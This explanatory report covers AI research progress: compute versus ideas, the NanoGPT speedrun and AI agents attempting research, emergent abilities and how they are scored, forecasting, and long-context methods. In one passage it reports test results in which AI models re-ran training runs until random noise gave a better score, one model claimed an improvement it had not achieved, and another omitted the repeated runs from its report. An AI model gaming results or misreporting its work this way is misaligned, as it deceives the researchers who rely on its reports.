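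The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each firm and year. Worse, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. This most undermines the estimate based on frontier experiments, because it makes the number of those experiments constant. The regression was therefore likely to find that firms hardly cut back on them as each one became more expensive. The figure of a third comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's assumption about that year's research costs would make the ratio two thirds, although only a change in the ratio over time would bias the results.

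The version with raw compute has better data, but it also has a problem. Whitfill and Wu point out that if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely.

The version based on frontier experiments makes research compute essential, but it also poses a problem for the stepwise account. If research compute grows at the same rate as the compute used to train the largest models, a laboratory can run the same number of frontier experiments each year. More compute would then lead to new methods only because larger experiments can reveal things that smaller ones couldn't.

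### Ten times as many experiments

Running ten times as many small experiments wouldn't bring ten times the progress either. Economists' models of research include a penalty for parallel effort, because people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the rate of progress as proportional to research effort raised to a power λ, which is below 1 if there is such duplication. With λ = 0.5, for example, ten times the effort would make progress 3.2 times as fast. The answers of researchers in Kokotajlo's survey imply that returns to compute diminish even faster, with ten times the compute about doubling progress.

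The size of the experiments also matters. Another hundred small runs will measure more precisely how a method behaves in small models, but they may not show how it behaves in a model a thousand times larger.

A contest called the NanoGPT speedrun provides unusually good evidence on how methods improve with effort. Participants train a small language model, with 124 million weights, to a fixed loss on eight H100s, and each new record is a faster version of the training program. In an April analysis, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

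Methods that participants took directly from papers or software libraries brought a 6.7-fold speedup, ones they adapted brought a 3.0-fold speedup, and ones they invented for the contest brought a 1.6-fold speedup. The first twenty records mostly caught up with research that others had already done. One record ran 30% faster by switching to a newly released attention library. METR counted that as a shallow contribution, although the library is sophisticated. Setting such a record takes little compute, but that is weak evidence of how much compute it took to discover the method behind it.

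One of those early speedrun records did introduce a new method, Muon, which is an algorithm for adjusting the weights. A full training run in the speedrun took less than 45 minutes at the time. Developers later used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. They had to adapt it to work at that size, but participants in a public contest had discovered it with small experiments.

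In July, METR (2026) interviewed two of the most successful participants, who held 25 records between them. Each had spent about $3,000 to $4,000 in total on chips for their records. They mostly tried ideas on a single chip and moved to eight for the final runs. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One participant tried about thirty ideas over three days before one of them, a new form of attention, worked and set a record.

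The two had worked about 140 hours on the six records that METR asked about in detail. At $150 an hour, that is $21,000, about three times what they had spent on compute for all 25 records. Overall, METR estimates that each further 1% of speed costs about $2,500 in human labour, but it considers this estimate very uncertain.

The contest makes compute look less important than it is in a large laboratory. Its training runs now take less than two minutes, so participants can test nearly any idea they have. METR notes that testing a pretraining method on a frontier model may cost millions of dollars in compute. A researcher with a hundred plausible ideas to test at that price would probably see compute as the bottleneck.

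### When AI systems run the experiments

AI agents can run experiments around the clock, so they can be used to test what many experiments achieve without a human expert choosing them. METR gave agents based on six models 32 H100s each and up to $10,000 to work on the speedrun for five days, starting from a record set in March 2026. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost in most runs. The best two agents, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. METR estimated that $10,000 of human labour would have made it about 4% faster.

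GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants, most of which changed the same few settings. The contest's maintainer judged some of the agents' ideas good enough to adopt, but described most of their work as "fiddling with knobs". For the newer models, each doubling of spending added roughly the same gain. METR found a much better return for people, whose cost per 1% improvement stayed about the same as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and once it has found those, running it again mostly repeats the search.

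The company Prime Intellect used far more compute on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 runs over two weeks and cut the number of steps to 2,930, against a human baseline of 2,990. They built heavily on improvements that people were posting during those weeks. When Prime Intellect limited the agents to ideas that passed a novelty check, they couldn't improve on the baseline at all, even though they could run plenty of experiments.

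A few months later, in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models tried a similar task without internet access. The best, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, which is 82% of the way to the human record of 2,600. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The models mostly found the same useful ideas, and giving them equal numbers of experiments barely changed their ranking. The better models checked whether a small gain was real, retried ideas that had failed under earlier settings, and removed parts that had stopped helping. The weaker ones sometimes dropped a good idea because their program had crashed while testing it.

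Skill in running and interpreting experiments can limit progress even when experiments and ideas are plentiful. This skill is improving quickly. In 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* reported that leading models still struggled to reproduce known speedrun records, even with detailed hints.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test set by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a post-training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI model in the test had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

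Sol's method gave 35% of the human method's improvement by a generous estimate, but it made training much slower. Adjusted for the slowdown, the figure was 15%. The method also seems to have come from ones Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although Fable 5 reported one. Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and more compute would have given them more chances to do this. Sol didn't mention the repeated runs in its report.

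The models clearly lacked a good idea, but having one wasn't enough. Newer models had probably seen the published method during training but still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of it from memory. Fable 5.1 started to build the method but gave up after several experiments went badly. Owen and Bye conclude that both generating ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. The test covers only one method, so it can't show how often either problem would occur.

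Researchers at Meta found a case where the number of experiments did seem to matter. In *Discovered, Not Designed*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 propose changes to the program that trains a language model with 185 million weights. They compared two ways of using the same amount of compute, thousands of GPU-hours in all. In one, each of five searches tested every change by training on the full set of text, which left enough compute for 14 rounds. In the other, each search trained on only 2% or 5% of the text and ran 100 rounds. The searches shared their results, and only changes that also worked on about 10% of the text received a full test.

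The searches with small experiments found 13 changes that passed the full test, and the best raised accuracy by 2.48%. The searches with full-sized experiments found none that passed, and their best change raised accuracy by 0.92%. The searches with small experiments ran seven times as many rounds, and their best gain was 2.7 times as large. Sharing results probably accounts for some of the difference. In separate searches for better recommendation systems, sharing raised the average best gain on ranking tasks from 7.0% to 9.0% without adding rounds.

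For this small model, many small experiments were better than a few large ones, and the small ones predicted well enough what would work on fifty times as much text. Frontier models are thousands of times larger, so developers have to extrapolate much further. Peng and colleagues also searched for better reinforcement learning methods and found changes that looked very good on the tasks used in the search. But when they tried the best ones on 632 new programming problems, the models solved slightly fewer than with the original method.

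## Abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow

Developers sometimes train a larger version of a language model and find that it can do something the smaller versions couldn't, without having found a method for producing that ability. If this happens often and without warning, increasing training compute could bring human-like abilities abruptly, even if nobody has a new idea.

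### GPT-3 and learning from examples

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put between 10 and 100 solved examples into the prompt (the text that the model continues), added an unsolved one, and let GPT-3 predict what came next. GPT-3 often answered correctly, even though its weights didn't change. Researchers call this in-context learning.

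OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, and had built nothing into it for learning from examples in a prompt. GPT-2 had already shown a weak form of this ability, called in-context learning, scoring 4% on one question-answering test, so it wasn't a complete surprise. Because loss falls smoothly as models grow, Brown and colleagues suspected that in-context learning would improve too. To test this, they trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion weights. On most tasks, scores rose fairly smoothly with size. The gap between scores with and without examples often widened too, so the larger models were making better use of the examples.

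Arithmetic was an exception. The second-largest model, with 13 billion weights, got about half of the two-digit sums right and less than 10% of every harder kind. The full GPT-3, which took about 13 times as much compute to train, got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit additions and about 25% of four-digit ones. Memorised answers can't explain much of this, because the researchers searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers also looked like failures to carry a one, which suggests that it was calculating its answers.

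The same eight models improved fairly smoothly at unscrambling words, but none of them could restore a word spelled backwards. Changing only the scale therefore produced gradual progress on some tasks, a jump on others and no progress on a few.

### Which abilities appeared, and at what scale

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples of abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Scores stay close to random guessing until compute reaches some threshold, then climb well above chance.

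| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition improves when the model writes out its working | LaMDA, 40 million weights | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher, 7 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Maths word problems improve when the prompt shows reasoning steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
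| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

LaMDA and PaLM are Google models. Each threshold marks the point where a score rises clearly above chance. Three-digit addition therefore has a threshold of 13 billion weights, although the model of that size still got more than nine in ten answers wrong.

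The amount of training compute at which an ability appears also depends on the model family. In one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, while LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP.

These abilities are much narrower than Besiroglu's unlocks. The full list has more than twenty entries across only about four and a half orders of magnitude of compute. At one unlock per thousandfold increase, the same range would contain one or two broad abilities. A jump in three-digit addition is therefore poor evidence that a broad ability such as agency will arrive suddenly.

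### The objection that the scoring creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose an answer consists of n tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. An all-or-nothing score counts the answer only if every token is right, which happens with probability

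S = pⁿ

As models grow, the chance p of getting each token right may rise steadily, while the chance S of getting all n tokens right stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. A graded score, such as the expected number of wrong tokens, n(1 − p), falls steadily. A firm that counted only flawless translations would miss gradual improvement in the same way.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped as the models grew when only fully correct answers counted, but improved gradually when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens. The paper also used many more test questions, because a short test can't distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from zero. With enough questions,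 even the small models did better than chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that produced many of the claimed jumps. More than 92% of these jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing measures: whether the answer matched the correct text exactly, and whether the model's top choice in a multiple-choice question was right. The paper rescored LaMDA on some of the multiple-choice tasks with a measure that accounts for the probability the model gave each option, and the jumps disappeared. It also produced jumps deliberately. A series of small image classifiers that improved steadily appeared to gain a sudden ability when they got credit for a set of images only if they classified every image correctly.

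Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported emergent abilities were products of the scoring, not that language models can't have any. One skill can also improve gradually but much faster than text prediction in general. By the formula above, if accuracy on three-digit addition rose from at most 10% to 80%, the loss on each token of the answer fell at least tenfold, whatever the value of n, since ln 0.10 / ln 0.80 is about 10. The scaling formula Gwern used for GPT-3 gives a fall of only about 12% in overall loss for the same increase in compute, so the overall loss would not have shown that arithmetic was improving so quickly.

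### Why all-or-nothing scores still matter

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* by comparing a growing model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps a little higher with each week of training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% within a short time. Barak accepted that a graded measure would show steady progress, but argued that many real tasks have a hurdle, especially reasoning tasks, because they require many steps in a row to be right.

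The formula for tokens also works for steps.

| Chance of getting each step right | All of 10 steps right | All of 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | less than 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

A modest-looking gain in accuracy per step, from 80% to 99%, turns a system that usually fails a ten-step task into one that usually succeeds. A model needs 93.3% accuracy per step for an even chance of completing ten steps and 99.3% for a hundred, so a task ten times as long requires about a tenth of the error rate per step. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and are never corrected. If the model could catch and correct nine out of ten of its own mistakes, an accuracy of 90% per step would effectively become 99%, and its success rate on ten steps would rise from 35% to 90% without any improvement in its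 first attempt at each step.

Barak also doubted that graded scores would solve the forecasting problem. To use such a score, a forecaster has to know the steps in a task, and people often don't know them until somebody has solved the task. A laboratory could predict a model's loss exactly and still not know which new tasks the model would solve with ten times the compute.

The two positions are largely compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues explained how steady progress can produce a jump in the score, and Barak explained why people should often care about the score that jumps. For example, a program that is 95% correct may be useless to the person running it.

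### Attempts to settle the question in 2024

Model size and compute are imperfect measures of how much a model has learned. Chinchilla, for example, outperformed the larger Gopher with the same training compute. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore plotted abilities against pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, and gave them 12 tests. All the models had the same design and were trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text.

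Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were two exam tests (MMLU and one in Chinese) and two versions of GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems. On these, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when the researchers gave the exam tests a graded score, the probability that the model assigned to the correct option, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain every jump. The 2.2 figure applies only to their models, because using different text or splitting it into tokens differently would change the loss.

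Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to see a jump coming. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker ones still. They described accuracy as

accuracy = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score of a model without the ability, A is how steeply the score rises, and E is the loss at which it starts to rise. They fine-tuned partly trained models on different amounts of data, measured how E changed, and extrapolated to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. On four tests in which larger models had already made the jump, the predictions of E were off by less than 0.1. In some cases the method worked with models that had only a quarter of the compute needed for the jump. At the recent fivefold yearly growth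 in training compute, that would be about ten months' warning.

### The part that chance plays

Developers rarely train a large model twice, so most graphs of emergent abilities show one model at each size. Training starts with random weights and uses the data in a random order. A number called the seed fixes both, and a different seed gives a slightly different model.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small Transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size, but the result for a typical model jumped from failure to success at a certain size. A researcher using the same method could therefore have seen either a smooth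 curve or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the random seeds.

The groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a graded score, so the models did differ in what they had learned. No model with fewer than three layers succeeded, but the typical model didn't succeed until the network was considerably larger than that.

The researchers found a similar split in a language model with half a billion weights. Training 80 copies from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset part of a finished model 80 times and trained it further on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies gave valid multiple-choice answers and others scored close to zero. A model three times as large learned the format nearly every time. Much of this jump therefore came from learning the answer format, a less impressive ability than the exam score might suggest.

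Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models as abilities suddenly appeared. They used models with 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each size, saved at 154 points during training. One task was to continue a sequence that had started to repeat itself. Some of the small models never learned to do this, and the others learned it at unpredictable times. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

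The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention mechanism in each layer of a Transformer. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly across tokens. Afterwards, some focused on the previous token and others on the token to copy. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the model saved just before it. This alone recovered most of the new performance. The study covers simple tasks in models thousands of times smaller than today's, so it can't show that complex abilities such as programming arise in the same way.

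### How well forecasting works now

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict scores from pretraining loss. Accuracy followed a simple, predictable curve on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, it fell as the models improved, went up and down, jumped, varied too much to interpret, or showed no trend. Small changes to the experiment could also change the pattern. On a common-sense test, accuracy went up and down in one study but followed a clean curve in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues relied on existing models and noted that better techniques might overcome these problems.

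Some of the disagreement about forecasting comes from the conditions of the experiments. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy followed simple power laws in compute under controlled conditions, but notes that real collections of models often break such laws. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), graded scores remove only some of the irregularity, and loss is a good guide to ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same. That condition seriously limits forecasts from published loss curves, because developers change their data from one model to the next.

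*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the records of open models to forecast accuracy. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curves. However, the network relies partly on a model's earlier accuracy, which helps little when every earlier score is at chance.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026), from a group at Stanford, describes a way to get information from models that fail a task completely, by giving them hints of adjustable strength. A hint can be the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model influences each word that the weaker one writes. Accuracy rose smoothly with hint strength, and a stronger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. In one series, models scored close to zero on GSM8K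 until they reached 10²² FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%.

The researchers fitted a single formula that predicts a model's score from its compute and the strength of the hint, then set the hint to zero to predict how a larger model would score without one. Using models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the score of a model with a thousand times as much compute. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%, while a standard scaling law was off by 13 points. Across several series of models and three tests, using hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

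That is a big improvement on a fourfold lead in compute, and it covers the thousandfold increase that Besiroglu associates with a new ability. It also weakens the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable in principle, since researchers could measure a trend that was hidden by scores near zero. But van Adrichem and colleagues were predicting the scores of models that already existed, and their best forecast used a stronger model with the solutions in its prompt. Every version of the method needs a set of problems and some source of help with the answers, so developers can use it to estimate when a known ability is likely to appear, but not to discover one that nobody has thought to test.

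### Why a sudden rise is different from a new idea

When an ability appears because a model got bigger, developers have moved further along an existing curve of ability against training compute. A new idea changes the curve, so developers can reach the same ability with less compute. To distinguish the effect of a new idea from that of scale, researchers have to hold compute roughly constant and see whether the ability still appears.

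PaLM gained one ability through scale alone and others with less scale than earlier models that lacked them. GPT-3 had failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suggested that its design might be to blame and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM in three sizes, all reading in one direction like GPT-3. The middle one, with about as much compute as GPT-3, made no clear progress on the test, but the largest, with almost ten times as much, scored above chance, so scale was enough without the change in design. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, however, the middle-sized PaLM did better than chance while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not, though both had more weights and compute. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and changes in design as possible reasons.

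A flat score is therefore weak evidence about whether an idea is missing. GPT-3's developers suspected a design flaw where more compute was enough, and someone else could just as easily wait for more compute when the design is at fault. Sometimes either greater scale or a different design can remove the same obstacle. In a simple artificial task, Baherwani and colleagues found that a different kind of network learned the necessary pattern about ten times better than a Transformer.

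Different parts of this evidence can support each of the two accounts. A jump that comes from scale alone doesn't support Byrnes's expectation of a breakthrough on a few chips, because the jump requires no discovery and happens only in the larger models. It also doesn't show that compute helps researchers discover methods.

Two other entries on Wei and colleagues' list do support that claim. Years before developers trained models to reason at length, researchers found that showing a model examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt improved its answers only once training compute reached about 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning a model to follow written instructions worsened its performance on new tasks at 7 × 10²¹ FLOP and improved it at 10²³. Both ideas are simple, but a researcher who tried them only on small models would have concluded that they didn't work. They fit Erdil's claim about innovations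 that work only at large scales better than most of the pretraining methods in Barnett's catalogue do. Once people knew that following instructions was possible, another group got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion weights by using a different design.

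## Long context

In early 2025, Erdil guessed that AI's next broad ability might be long context, the ability to work well with very long inputs. GPT-3's context window, the most text it could process at once, held 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, according to Dataku's *Every major LLM's context window, charted over time*. The leading models of late 2026 accept about a million tokens. Developers had to remove several separate limits to reach that length.

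### Why context windows were short

Because attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons.

The rest of the network does the same amount of work per token, however long the text is. If a model represents each token by d numbers, this takes about 24d² operations per token in each layer. One comparison takes about 4d operations, and the average token has n/2 earlier ones, so comparisons add about 2nd. Relative to the rest of the work, that is

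2nd / 24d² = n / 12d

GPT-3 has 96 layers and d = 12,288. Suppose a Transformer of this size, with ordinary attention, read 1,048,576 tokens instead of 2,048.

| | 2,048 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per attention head | 2.1 million | 550 billion | 262,000-fold |
| Work on comparisons, relative to the rest | 1.4% | 710% | 512-fold |
| Total arithmetic | | | 4,100-fold |
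| Memory for keys and values | 10 gigabytes | 5 terabytes | 512-fold |

The last row is a separate problem. Each layer computes a key and a value for every token. The key is used to score how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value is the information they take from it. While generating text, the model keeps all the keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them for each new token. At two bytes per number, they would take up five terabytes, enough to fill 62 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

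A Transformer also needs a position encoding to represent the order of the tokens. If it has trained only on positions up to 2,048, it usually does badly at later positions, even on a machine with plenty of memory.

### Attention without storing every score

The standard program for attention wrote all the scores to the chip's main memory and read them back to turn them into weights. For a million tokens, the scores of a single head in a single layer would take 2.2 terabytes. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) showed how to get the same result without storing the scores.

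A graphics chip has a large main memory and a tiny, much faster one next to its arithmetic units. FlashAttention loads the keys and values into the fast memory one block at a time, calculates the scores for that block, and adds the result to a running average. The difficulty is that the weights have to add up to one, which seems to require all the scores at once. A score s gets the weight e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all tokens. FlashAttention therefore keeps the largest score so far, m, and the running sum ℓ of e^(s − m). If the next block has largest score m′ and sum ℓ′, then

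new ℓ = e^(m − M)·ℓ + e^(m′ − M)·ℓ′

where M is the larger of m and m′. The algorithm rescales the running average in the same way, so the final answer is exact. During training, it recalculates the scores when it needs them again.

In a test on GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than standard attention but moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. Its memory use grows in proportion to the text's length, but its arithmetic still grows with the square of the length.

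Longer inputs were enough to produce one new ability. In the Path-X test, a model reads an image pixel by pixel, as about 16,000 tokens, and decides whether a line connects two points. Dao and colleagues trained the first Transformer to do better than guessing on this test, and it answered 61.4% correctly.

### Stretching the position encoding

Many language models use rotary position encoding. It groups the numbers in each token's query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query with a key from an earlier token, only the difference between their rotations matters, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are. Some arrows complete a circle in about six tokens, while the slowest take more than 50,000. Training on texts of 2,048 tokens covers only a small part of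 the slowest arrows' circle, and longer texts rotate them to angles that did not occur in training.

*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023) proposed extending a model's window from L to L′ tokens by multiplying each position by L/L′. With L = 2,048 and L′ = 32,768, the 32,000th token gets position 2,000, within the range used in the model's original training. Neighbouring tokens are then only a sixteenth of a position apart, so the model needs some further training. This took only a few hundred training steps, according to *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (2024). *YaRN* (2023) gives the figure as a few billion tokens, several orders of magnitude fewer than pretraining.

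A pseudonymous developer called kaiokendev had the same idea at about the same time, and *PoSE* (2023) credits both. Later versions, including YaRN, slow the arrows by different amounts. The fast arrows, which distinguish neighbouring words, hardly change, while the slow ones are slowed enough to stay within the range seen in training.

### Storing less and splitting the text

Developers reduced memory use by letting several attention heads share one set of keys and values. If groups of eight heads shared them in the example above, five terabytes would shrink to about 620 gigabytes. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that sharing also adds to FlashAttention's savings, because the chip has less data to move. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead stored a compressed list of numbers for each token, from which its model could reconstruct the keys and values. It introduced this method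 in May 2024 in DeepSeek-V2, which had a 128,000-token window, compared with 4,000 tokens for its main model six months earlier.

Ring attention, which researchers at Berkeley published in 2023, splits a text that is still too large for one chip across many. Each chip holds one section of the text. It calculates attention for the keys and values it has, then passes them to its neighbour and receives the next set. After a full circle, each chip has calculated attention between its section and all the others. It combines the partial results using the running sums from FlashAttention. This method spreads the arithmetic over more chips but doesn't reduce it.

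Sparse attention reduces the computation by skipping most comparisons between tokens. Simple versions compare each token only with its neighbours and a few fixed positions. In newer versions, a scoring step that takes little compute picks out the earlier tokens that seem most relevant, and the model applies full attention only to those. If each token were compared with 2,048 others in a text of a million tokens, the number of full comparisons would fall about 250-fold. But the scoring step may miss a token that turns out to matter.

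These methods make long inputs computationally practical, but a model still has to learn to use them. Training on long texts throughout would waste compute, so developers usually pretrain with a short context window and extend it afterwards, as *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (2024) describes. Meta extended Llama 3's window from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, using about 800 billion of its 15.6 trillion training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, the extension from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens took about 4% of the training chip-hours.

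### From two thousand tokens to a million

| Date | Model | Advertised context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 |
| June 2023 | GPT-4, long version | 32,000 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 million |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.05 million |

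The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Epoch AI, which found that the longest windows grew about 30-fold a year between mid-2023 and mid-2025. The two latest figures come from a November 2026 EconoTimes report on a cloud company's model catalogue and from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. The best models' advertised windows are shorter than Gemini's was in 2024. At 30-fold a year, Gemini's two million tokens would have grown to about ten billion by November 2026.

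Developers probably stopped because of cost and usefulness. Anthropic announced in March 2024 that its Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens, but it initially offered 200,000. The programmer Simon Willison noted this in 2025, when a later Claude model got the longer window. OpenAI still doubles the input price of GPT-6.2 Astra for requests above 272,000 tokens.

### How much of the window models can use

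Advertised context windows can be very misleading. Epoch AI estimated the input length at which each model would still answer 80% of questions correctly, averaged over a test of following a story and a test of finding a passage in a conversation. Llama 4 Scout has a ten-million-token window, but its estimate was 464 tokens. The estimate for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 877,000 tokens, compared with only 26,000 for the version from a month earlier. The best result had risen more than 250-fold in nine months, but such large differences between versions suggest that the measure is noisy. The story test also stopped at 192,000 tokens, so the highest estimates are partly extrapolations.

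The passage-finding test gets harder when the conversation contains more passages that resemble the right one. Epoch AI used the version with one similar passage. With seven, even Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens. The software company CodingFleet lists scores of 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 74.0% for GPT-5.5 on this harder version, for inputs between about half a million and a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 96.3% for the model it released in September 2026, and 100% at half that length. Willison (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the field's ongoing difficulties.

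Using a long text involves more than finding a passage in it. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on eight kinds of task, including combining scattered facts, tracing links through a network and understanding a large body of code. When the tests were extended from 128,000 tokens to a million, the overall score fell by 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 8.5%, and the largest drop was 60.5%. Some of these losses arose because the text exceeded a model's context window and the researchers cut out the middle to make it fit.

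The losses also differed by task. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47, but it still scored 98 at learning from examples in a million-token prompt. Models that reason before answering generally lost less, possibly because of the reasoning itself or other differences in training. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, so its best retrieval results are already out of date.

Models remain weaker at reasoning over long inputs than at retrieving information from them. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models did quite well at 128,000 tokens, but that performance "uniformly crashes" as the tasks become harder. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 81% for that model on a test of long-context reasoning. This leaves more room for improvement than its near-perfect retrieval score, though the two scores aren't directly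 comparable.

Models also make things up more often when they have more to read. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median accuracy loss of 10.4 percentage points. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of inventing answers about things that weren't in the documents rose from 3% to 12%. Newer open models can lose accuracy even within short inputs. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and found that both used evidence in the middle of a text less well than evidence near either end.

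Long context is harder for agents to handle because their own actions keep adding text. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), most models completed more than 70% of tasks with 8,000 tokens of context, but accuracy dropped quickly as the context grew. At the longer lengths, the leading closed models did two to three times as well as the open ones.

### Notes and summaries as a substitute

Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that if an agent records its work as screenshots, a million tokens of context cover at most half an hour. Ten million would cover about six hours, and ten billion about eight months.

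Developers therefore let agents continue past the end of the window. The usual method is compaction, in which the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. Each summary can leave out details, such as why an attempted fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an option in its coding tool Codex that lets the model keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes omit.

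Such tools can make a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's software, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compacts long conversations. The comparison doesn't show how much each of those two features contributed.

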